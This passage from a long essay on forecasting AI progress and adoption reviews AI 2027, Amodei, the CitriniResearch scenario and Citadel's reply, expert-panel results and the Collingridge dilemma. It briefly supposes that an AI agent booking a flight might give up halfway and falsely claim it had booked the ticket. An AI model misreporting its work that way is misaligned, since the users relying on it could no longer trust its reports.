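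Shah, He and colleagues (2026) lend Watters some support in *Refusing Educational Technology*. They examined the positions people take on technology in schools and concluded that optimism is the default, even among critics who worry about inequality, and that few people regard refusal as a legitimate response. The paper is an essay, so it doesn't measure how many teachers feel unable to refuse, but it describes the pressure Watters has in mind.

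Narayanan and Kapoor don't use "normal" to approve of AI or to call it trivial. Their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute states that the word "is not to understate its impact". In their later guide they add that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable either, and they cite two effects that surprised most observers, AI companions and "AI psychosis", the delusions that some people have developed while using chatbots. They also reject the idea that technology determines social outcomes, which puts them closer to Watters than her talk suggests. *AI is Manna for Writing Studies* makes a similar distinction for teachers of writing, who can connect AI to questions their field has always asked without normalising it.

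This answers the charge of triviality, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of persuasion, which Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede. They call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction" and say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have conveyed that they were offering an alternative to the superintelligence view. They also write that AI "is not going away". Watters has called a similar claim, that generative AI is here to stay, an assertion and not a fact.

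Still, people's ability to refuse AI tools probably depends less on the choice of word than on how the tools reach them. After Emily's school district eventually blocked ChatGPT on pupils' devices, her daughter's friends told her that students were using Microsoft's Copilot instead.

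## Public expectations of sudden upheaval

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, although fewer than a quarter of them use it regularly, according to a February poll by YouGov (2026). The best-known predictions of upheaval depend on quite different chains of events, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

### AI that speeds up AI research

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that trains AI mainly to help with AI research. By early 2026, the AI makes the company's work on methods for training and running models 50 per cent faster. By January 2027 a better model can triple the pace, and each improvement helps to produce the next. During that year the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at every task.

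Faster research on algorithms may bring diminishing returns. Suppose the cost of training a certain model has been halving every year, and AI then makes this research a hundred times faster. The cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before further savings ran out.

A later note in *AI 2027* says that 2027 had been its authors' single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 while they were writing, and that they kept 2027 partly "because it would be annoying to change".

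For most people in the story, little changes at first. By late 2026 junior programmers struggle to find work and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington, but AI has also created jobs. Kokotajlo told the 80,000 Hours podcast that when AI becomes superintelligent inside the companies, most people will still be doing their jobs much as they do today. His forecast is therefore hard to test with adoption data, because until shortly before the upheaval he would expect to see offices where clerks use a chatbot for half an hour a week.

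After that, the speed of change depends on how fast superintelligent systems could build robots and factories. Kokotajlo agrees that regulation and slow human learning would delay this "enormously", which is why it takes a whole year in the story. He starts from how fast the American economy changed during the Second World War, and guesses that superintelligent managers could be about five times faster, because the best industrialists are already much faster than ordinary ones and so human ability doesn't seem to be near a limit. This is probably the weakest step, because some physical processes, such as concrete hardening, take the same time however good the manager is.

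### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei's best-known forecast depends less on AI improving itself. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and called them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* uses the same image for a later stage of the AI 2027 scenario, in which 400,000 copies of one model do research together.

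Amodei predicted that such systems could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That is roughly ten times the normal speed. Thinking speed alone might suggest a far larger gain, but experiments and clinical trials take time however clever the researchers are. Patients would notice the progress only as treatments reached them.

His warning that half of all entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear requires much less. AI would only have to do a trainee's tasks well enough for employers to stop hiring trainees. He gave the warning in May 2025 and said this could take up to five years. Economists have found little sign of overall job losses so far, but the forecast runs until 2030, so it is too early to call it wrong.

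### A fictional crisis and a reply from Wall Street

CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) describes an economic collapse that requires no superintelligence. The investment research firm published it on 22 February 2026, using an idea from its co-author Alap Shah, and it became widely known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It takes the form of a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and share prices have fallen 38 per cent from their peak. The collapse comes from a loop:

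1. AI agents improve, and companies lay off office workers.
2. The companies spend part of the savings on more AI, which lets them lay off more people.
3. The dismissed workers spend less, so businesses that sell to consumers lose revenue.
4. Those businesses cut staff and buy AI to protect their profits.

In an ordinary recession, companies with falling sales also cut investment. CitriniResearch argues that falling sales wouldn't slow the loop in this way, because companies would replace spending on wages with spending on AI. In its example, a company that spent $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, while its total spending has fallen from $105 million to $90 million.

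The losses also fall on people who spend a lot. According to the memo, the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, so a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment cuts non-essential spending by 3 or 4 per cent. Software companies then default on their loans, and lenders begin to doubt the mortgages of people who had seemed certain to repay.

CitriniResearch called all this "a scenario, not a prediction" and was certain that parts of it would not happen, but investors took it seriously. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's fall in share prices may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

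The trading firm Citadel Securities replied within days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, Fortune). Its *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) argues that people confuse recursive technology, which helps to improve itself, with recursive adoption. AI may improve at an accelerating rate, but companies still have to integrate it, regulators respond, and later users gain less than earlier ones. Citadel Securities expects adoption to follow an S-curve. It noted that the share of Americans using AI daily for work had been fairly stable and that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11 per cent in a year.

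That reading of adoption has held up reasonably well, since Gallup found that frequent use of AI at work grew quickly but not explosively up to August 2026.

Citadel Securities also argues that replacing office workers on a large scale would require far more computing power, which would raise the price of computing until machines cost more than people and companies stopped replacing them. CitriniResearch assumes that an AI agent will end up costing little more than its electricity. Which of them is right depends on whether chips and efficiency improve faster than demand grows, and neither can know that.

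A third argument, from Citadel Securities, is that output can't surge while total demand collapses, because in national accounting any rise in output must be matched by a rise in consumption, investment, government spending or net exports. That is correct, but it weakens the scenario less than Citadel Securities implies. In the memo's boom, companies invest heavily in AI, and by the middle of 2027 output is falling, so the scenario is consistent with the accounting. Total demand can also hold up while dismissed workers do badly, because the owners of AI companies spend and invest more.

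Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) accepts that old institutions adopt AI slowly but asks what happens if new firms overtake them. Suppose an insurer with 1,000 staff hardly uses AI, while a start-up with 20 staff uses it for everything and takes a third of the insurer's customers. Surveys would show that about 2 per cent of workers in the two firms relied heavily on AI, even though those workers served a third of the market. Citadel Securities' adoption figures would not show such a change until the insurer began dismissing people.

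Bloch (2026), in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, copied the memo's format and date to describe the opposite outcome, with unemployment at 3.1 per cent. He argues that the assumptions behind the pessimistic version have failed every time in the past two centuries. CitriniResearch had anticipated this objection and replied that new jobs always needed people to do them, but AI is improving at the tasks displaced workers would move to. Each scenario is coherent if the reader accepts its assumptions, so coherence is no reason to prefer either.

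### What people tell pollsters

AI use is widespread in the United States, and so is worry about it. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 51 per cent of Americans had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37 per cent in April 2025. The share who had used it to analyse data rose from 17 to 27 per cent. Yet about seven in ten thought AI would cut jobs, and a slight majority thought it was advancing faster than they had expected. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) reported that majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly and would put their personal information at risk. In the same survey, 38 per cent of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work.

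Asking people whether AI will reduce the number of jobs doesn't measure how suddenly they expect that to happen. Someone who expects AI to remove one job in a hundred over twenty years gives the same answer as someone who expects half of all jobs to disappear by 2030. People also seem less worried about their own workplace. American employees surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise employment slightly at their own firms.

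Many people who don't use AI much feel that it has changed their lives. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026) reports that 58 per cent of 1,741 voters surveyed in February said AI had made their life noticeably different from a few years ago. YouGov found in the same month that only 23 per cent of Americans used AI regularly. The polls covered different groups, but if the figures are roughly comparable, at least 35 per cent of people noticed a difference but did not use AI regularly. They may have been thinking of a child's homework, strange pictures online or news of layoffs.

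Regular use is growing, though. NORC's *AmeriSpeak AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that daily use of AI in personal life rose from 15 to 21 per cent between April and November 2025. The share who had never used it for personal purposes fell from roughly half to 38 per cent, so more people were trying it for the first time than making it a daily habit.

### Earlier predictions and what happened

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher who later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would soon read medical scans better than they did. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction.

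The Mayo Clinic is a good place to test Hinton's reasoning because it bought the tools eagerly and still wanted more radiologists. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and faster readings may lead doctors to order more scans. But one hospital can't represent a profession, and the clinic may have grown for other reasons.

Following his advice would also have been risky. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped training them in 2016, the supply of new ones would have run out around 2021, and hospitals could not have restored it quickly.

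Kokotajlo has a better record, at least on technology. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 looks like*. AI 2027 credits the essay with predicting chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and training runs costing $100 million. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but write that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. For example, he expected propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate ideological territories. But he also foresaw a political decision, the sweeping American controls on chip exports.

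AI 2027 has fared similarly so far. In February, its forecasters graded their own work in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the story. OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the best model in mid-2025 scored 74.5 per cent on a standard programming test, below the predicted 85 per cent.

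By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in the story. The forecasters' largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. They had also seen no sign that China's government had merged the country's AI projects, as it does in the story.

In November the forecasters became much more confident. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guesses AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI is speeding up AI research five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. All the forecasters now think an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows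 the work. However, METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and a figure near the bottom of that range would support the new forecast much less.

People outside the AI 2027 project have also begun to take fast forecasts more seriously. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had expected automated programmers to arrive later than AI 2027 did, writes that many of AI 2027's specific predictions now seem "scarily close" to reality. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Expert forecasters of world events and the general public had expected much too little progress, while leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. These results concern what AI can do, so they don't show that the same leaders' forecasts about employment are reliable.

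Some predictions are too vague to check. In July 2026 Sam Altman said in a podcast interview that "we are now, like, in the singularity". In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) compares this with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's version, an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. Altman's version begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. He can treat each new capability as another sign of it, so hardly anything could prove him wrong.

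### Why adoption feels sudden

Narayanan and Kapoor at first attributed the feeling of sudden change to a bias, since people tend to think the change they are living through is bigger than those they have already adapted to. They now think the feeling has a real cause: people have to decide for themselves whether to use new technology that is no longer too expensive for them. A family that couldn't afford a computer in 1985 could put off working out what it would do with one, but people who ignore a new function in a free chatbot are making a choice.

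People also have to make this choice repeatedly. Suppose the housing clerk hears about one new AI function a month, perhaps for summarising case files or taking notes in meetings. By the end of the year she has tried one of the twelve and barely uses AI, but she has had to think about it every month, often while somebody warned her that she would fall behind. This would help explain why so many people in the Change Research survey felt a difference that their own use doesn't account for.

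### Codebreakers and game hobbyists

A few fields have changed within weeks. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a well-known online list of unsolved historical ciphers, told the news agency AFP in October 2026 that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September (*'Mixed feelings'*). One of them, the engineer Carter Church, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours.

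The same month, 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that the hobbyist site decomp.dev was closing. Its users worked out the source code of commercial games from the finished programs, work that used to take teams of volunteers years. With AI, individual hobbyists could do much of it alone, and according to the site's announcement, this had broken the community side of the work.

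In both fields, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A wrong key usually turns a long cipher into gibberish, while the right one produces readable French. Someone rebuilding a game can convert the new code into a program and have a computer compare it with the original, byte by byte. An AI agent can therefore make thousands of attempts and discard the failures without asking a person. Very short ciphers are an exception, because several readings may make sense.

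There were also few institutional barriers. The ciphers were online, and the hobbyists already had the games. Nobody needed an employer's approval, and a failed attempt did no harm. One enthusiast with a good model could finish a job alone, so it hardly mattered that most people had never tried. Copyright law could still restrict what people do with a rebuilt game, but it didn't stop them from rebuilding it.

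Commercial programming has only some of these features. Developers can run automatic tests, but a new product has no original to compare it with, and colleagues have to agree on what it should do. Radiology has fewer, since a mistake can kill a patient and a hospital may not learn for months whether a reading was right.

These two cases are well known because the change was so abrupt, and nobody has counted the fields with similar features where little happened. The features are therefore a plausible but not yet tested explanation. They still suggest which parts of an ordinary job might change first. In the housing office, an agent could quickly take over the rent accounts work because software can check every total, though software has no such check for whether a letter treats a tenant fairly.

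## What the pattern means for forecasting

"When will AI transform law?" is a poor forecasting question because several different events could count as the answer. A model might draft good contracts years before most lawyers use one, and legal advice might not get cheaper until years after that. Since 2025, forecasters have been badly wrong about what AI can do but roughly right about how much people use it. Most of them also correctly expected the wider economy to change little by now.

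### Three questions about lawyers

A forecaster could replace the vague question with these:

1. *Capability.* When will an AI system draft leases that experienced property lawyers, not knowing who wrote them, rate at least as highly as a trainee's in 95 cases out of 100?
2. *Adoption and depth.* In 2030, what share of lawyers will use AI for drafting in a typical week, and for what share of their working hours?
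3. *Effects.* How much will the price of a standard lease, and the number of trainees that law firms hire, have changed by 2030?

Forecasters can settle the question about drafting with a blind test, the one about use with a survey, and the one about effects with records of prices and hiring.

An error about one of these does not necessarily make the others wrong. Suppose a forecaster thought AI would not draft leases this well until 2030, and it does so in 2027. Her forecast that 40 per cent of lawyers will draft with AI in 2030 may still be right, because insurers, clients and professional rules also affect that number. She could also be right about use and wrong about effects. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that legal services are so competitive that productivity gains feed an arms race and bring society little benefit. For example, if AI cuts the work on a court filing from ten hours to five,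 each side may submit two filings. The clients then pay for the same ten hours, and the judge has twice as much to read.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a breakthrough should change a forecast about effects. Suppose she gives these probabilities:

- 50 per cent that AI drafts this well by 2028
- 40 per cent that most lawyers use it by 2030, if it does
- 30 per cent that leases become a quarter cheaper, if most lawyers use it

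The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6 per cent. If a new model then passes the drafting test, the first number becomes 1 and the chance doubles to 12 per cent, so cheaper leases are still unlikely. She should raise it further only if the model is good enough to justify changing the other two numbers as well.

Experts seem to disagree mostly about the later steps. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress. Two economists could therefore agree on when every new model will arrive and still make very different forecasts for 2030.

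### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

One difficulty specific to adoption forecasts is that nobody knows the ceiling of the logistic curve in advance. Suppose 5 per cent of lawyers use a drafting tool today and the growth rate r is 1 a year. The ceiling might be 100 per cent, or only 60 per cent if the other 40 per cent spend their days in court or have clients who forbid the tool.

| Years from now | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 60% |
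|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 28.0% | 24.1% |
| 3 | 51.4% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 74.2% | 49.9% |
| 6 | 95.5% | 58.4% |

The curves are 0.6 percentage points apart after one year, well within the random error of most surveys, and 37 points apart after six years.

In practice the forecaster wouldn't know the growth rate either. With a ceiling of 60 per cent and a rate of 1.06, adoption would also be 12.5 per cent after one year, and only 2 points below the higher curve after two. Adoption grows fastest at half the ceiling, so the first real clue to the ceiling is the level at which growth starts to slow, which is 30 per cent of lawyers on the lower curve and 50 per cent on the higher one.

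Until then, asking which lawyers could never use the tool, and why, is more useful than fitting a curve more carefully. A professional forecaster reasons this way about self-driving cars in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He expects the cars to spread almost everywhere eventually, but he thought 7 per cent by 2027 was too high because companies have to expand city by city and deal with one regulation after another.

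### What the two camps agreed on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the joint essay Asterisk published in November 2025, grew out of a two-day workshop that July. Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini went there to look for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none, and Carlini drafted a list of the views the two camps shared.

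Besides agreeing that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, they shared several forecasts:

- Most existing benchmarks will probably saturate within a few years, meaning that AI will match or beat expert humans on them.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still fail at a simple job such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and people will still do most jobs early that year.
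- AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.

Booking a flight shows why high scores may not lead to wide use. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't give up halfway and then claim to have booked the ticket. An AI that does this once in fifty attempts could score very well on a test and still need somebody to check every booking.

The camps disagree about the size of this gap between scores and usefulness. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think a few benchmarks are important evidence of how close companies are to automating AI research. One of these is RE-Bench, which tests AI on tasks from that research.

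Narayanan and Kapoor say their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the decade. The other three give no such condition, but their forecasts imply one. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, so they will have been largely wrong if, in 2036, AI still can't do most of what top humans can do.

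In an exchange on Second Thoughts, Lifland argued that plenty of evidence will appear before strong AGI, but that people may not change their minds because none of it will be a "smoking gun". A disagreement over revenue in the same exchange shows how that could happen. Kokotajlo pointed to the revenue of AI companies, which had overtaken the forecast in AI 2027, as a fairly direct sign of what AI can do in the real world. The essay's author replied that revenue was extraordinarily high for such a young technology but very low for systems as capable as the benchmarks implied. Both readings are reasonable, so revenue can't settle the dispute unless each side says beforehand what figure it expects.

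### Benchmarks and discoveries

The forecast about benchmarks has held up well. The joint authors thought AI might saturate the leading tests by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even the third version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, people could solve all of it, but the best models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

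That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and on the standard setup the model scored 70.3 per cent. The joint authors had in mind a single system that needs no adjusting for each task, so the lower score may be fairer. Even so, progress was faster than the essay's dates required. Over the same months, the share of American working hours that involve AI hardly changed, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a saturated benchmark doesn't mean an automated job.

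The forecast that AI will still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029 has failed for mathematics, more than two years early. Todd notes that in September 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. The Riemann proof followed in November, written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

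Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof leaves some room to argue over the word "independently", but the results OpenAI published in October leave much less. Mowshowitz's post *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model found the solutions largely alone, although people chose the problems.

The forecast still holds outside mathematics. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Kapoor's team describes a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to verify and tasks where it isn't. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but reviewers of a research paper also have to decide whether its question was worth asking.

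### Can AI forecast better than people?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think that every forecast has some "irreducible error", because part of the future can't be worked out from the available information, and that good teams with simple tools are already close to that limit.

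*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting systems on the forecasting website Metaculus. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

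Individual results were mixed. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in Wilson's comparison. But AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in September in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he doubted that AI could compete with the best human forecasters, then changed his mind within a year. He works with a company that builds such systems, but his earlier scepticism makes him more persuasive.

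ForecastBench, a separate test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, also shows AI forecasting as well as skilled humans. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the test compares new AI systems with human forecasts collected in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. It doesn't apply to Wilson's comparison, where people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

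If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about irreducible error, the bots should now level off close to the professionals. The prediction fails if the bots clearly outperform a professional team over the next few seasons.

### What expert panels expected

The largest set of forecasts that separates capability, adoption and effects comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, including Narayanan, describe the panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. Members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions.

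The panel's forecasts of AI capability were far too low. The median expert thought AI would score 75 per cent by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Only 23 per cent expected a score of at least 90 per cent by then. According to Todd, AI reached 94 per cent in September 2026.

The same happened with the Millennium Prize Problems. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2027, rising to 60 per cent by 2040. One event can't prove that a 10 per cent forecast was wrong, but the reasoning behind the low forecasts has held up poorly. Many of these forecasters noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Although that record was a good guide to how fast people solve them, it was a poor guide to how fast AI would.

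The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's new forecasts from spring 2026. One question was about the longest software tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to the year-end forecast.

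Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress too. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, among 413 people who made forecasts for 2025 in a survey, Larsen finished 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. Both did worst on RE-Bench, where they had expected faster progress than occurred.

The panel's forecasts of adoption were much closer. The experts' median forecasts had AI assisting 4 per cent of American working hours in 2025, 8 per cent in 2027 and 18 per cent in 2030, according to Manifold's prediction market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*. Todd puts the actual share at the end of 2025 at 5.7 per cent.

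The experts again underestimated the level of AI use, but they overestimated its growth. The survey had given them a wrong starting figure, that AI assisted 2 per cent of hours in late 2024. The economists behind that estimate later revised it to a range of 1.6 to 6.6 per cent, with a midpoint of 4.1. The experts expected the share to double in about a year, but it grew by about 40 per cent.

The forecast for 2027 could still prove correct, but use would have to rise by about a quarter from its level in the second quarter of 2026, or by half from the lower August figure. To reach 18 per cent in 2030, use would have to grow by about a third every year from August 2026, which is slightly slower than it grew in 2025 but faster than it has grown since.

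Economists expect AI to improve greatly without changing the economy much by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the paper by Karger and colleagues, reports a survey of 69 economists conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they put a 61 per cent chance on moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even moderate progress would mean AI that can finish coding tasks that take a person five days and run research laboratories with little supervision. Yet they expected economic growth and employment to stay close to past trends. Some cited the decades that passed before electrification and computers raised productivity, while others pointed to ageing populations or the time it takes to build power plants.

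The economists gave a 14 per cent chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms all software engineers and can run a company as well as a very competent chief executive. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5 per cent a year up to 2050, compared with 2.5 per cent in the ordinary forecast. The faster growth would make the economy about 25 per cent larger in 2050. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6 to 55 per cent, and AI would cause about half of the fall, or 10 million jobs.

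These forecasts are very uncertain. In the rapid scenario, the economists' 80 per cent range for growth in 2050 ran from 1 to 7 per cent a year. Growth of 3.5 per cent also seems low for a world in which AI does almost all office work better than people. The economists may have judged the bottlenecks correctly, or they may not have taken the scenario fully seriously.

Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. They deserve only modest credit, because national output rarely changes course within 18 months, and anyone who predicts little change will usually be right.

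Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the best AI forecasters succeeded by taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Events that depend on a few people's decisions are harder to predict, because no such graph can show how voters will respond to an AI disaster or whether the United States and China will negotiate.

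Credentials are also a poor guide to whose forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions from a 2022 tournament on subjects including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress since early 2025 more than AI experts had.

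### What to track, and how often

Generative AI use among American adults has been growing by only about 2 percentage points a quarter, which is no larger than the random error between two waves of a quarterly survey, so one new wave doesn't justify a new forecast. It makes sense to look at the figures when they come out but to judge the trend over at least four waves.

| What to track | Where to find it | How often to check |
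|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI completes reliably | METR's measurements | With each leading model |
| Success at open-ended work | Tests by Kapoor and colleagues | With each new round |
| Share of workers who use AI every week | Gallup's surveys | Quarterly, judged over a year |
| Share of working hours that involve AI | Harvard University's tracker | Quarterly, judged over a year |
| Share of firms that use AI | Census Bureau data | Twice a year |
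| Trainee hiring, prices and output per hour | Official statistics and trade bodies | Yearly |

Anyone who tracks these numbers should record how the researchers produced them. The Census Bureau changed the method of its business survey in late 2025. Allen reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68 per cent in the year before the change. A forecaster who compared figures from before and after the change could easily mistake the new method's effect for a change in growth. AI 2027's forecasters had a similar problem when they graded their work in February 2026. Their estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research came out at only 17 per cent of the predicted pace. They explained on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point.

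Yearly summaries are convenient but can leave out important details. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption of generative AI at close to 53 per cent of the population within three years, but that figure doesn't measure how deeply people use it.

Organisations can now also afford forecasts about their own affairs. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, whereas AI systems now match them on traditional questions. A law firm could ask an AI system every quarter what share of its competitors will advertise AI-drafted leases by next year. The firm should be more careful with conditional questions, such as how its income would change if it cut its prices, because Alexander lists these among the things AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do.

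User counts can fail to show an abrupt change, so the best early warning would probably be if the share of working hours that involve AI doubled within a year. Even that figure could fail to show a change at first if it were limited to one profession. If every lawyer in the United States went from two hours a week with AI to twenty, the Harvard University tracker would barely register it, because lawyers are fewer than one in a hundred American workers.

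## Preparing institutions before use spreads

New York City's school system, the largest in the United States, lifted its restriction on ChatGPT in May 2023 and published its first draft AI rules 34 months later. At one American college, the share of students using AI rose from under 10% to more than 80% in less than two years.

The case for planning early is that people can adopt AI tools faster than institutions can make rules for them. Anyone can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but a school board or a hospital needs months to draft a rule, consult people about it and train staff to follow it. Meanwhile, people build habits. Once teachers have planned a year of lessons around a tool, a rule that would have required no extra work at the start means redoing those lessons. Planners need to know how far adoption could move while they write the rule, but not where it will level off.

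### Collingridge's dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the technology policy researcher David Collingridge argued that a government can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but knows too little about its harms to say what should change. By the time the harms are clear, people and firms depend on the technology. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

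*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an American law review article, compares the dilemma with forty years of experience and concludes that it is real but seldom disabling. Regulators often started late, as they did with car exhaust, and then caught up. They did best where a new technology caused a familiar kind of harm, such as smoke from a new type of factory. They struggled most where the harm depended on how people behaved, or where the technology was diffuse and hard to define.

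Employers can set rules for some risks of office AI immediately, but other risks take years to understand. When council staff in Eindhoven uploaded residents' files to ChatGPT, it was an ordinary leak of personal data through a new tool, so the council could have written a sensible rule against it in the week ChatGPT came out. Nobody could have written an equally good rule that early for trainees who draft with AI, because it takes years to see whether they still learn to write. An employer can ban the uploads now and keep checking whether trainees are learning.

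Collingridge advised decision-makers to choose options that would be cheap to correct, because he did not expect better predictions to solve the problem he described. He called the cost of correcting a mistake the "control cost". If that cost is unknown in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs. He also recommended moving in small steps, keeping alternatives available and monitoring a technology even after it is established.

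His examples of inflexible technology included nuclear power and the American space shuttle, which took years to build and needed a great deal of capital. By contrast, an office can often cancel a chatbot subscription within a month, but changes to the work around it are harder to undo. If a housing office has cut two posts because letters now take less time, cancelling the subscription won't bring the two people back.

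### How far use can grow while a policy is written

In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) surveyed students at Middlebury College in Vermont between December 2024 and February 2025. They asked current users of generative AI when they had first used it for academic purposes. Based on their answers, adoption rose from 9.4 per cent before the spring term of 2023 to 82.7 per cent by the autumn term of 2024.

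The logistic curve turns these two figures into a growth rate. If the ceiling is 100 per cent, the quantity ln(A / (1 - A)) rises by r every year, where A is the share of students who have adopted:

- At 9.4 per cent, it is ln(0.094 / 0.906) ≈ -2.27.
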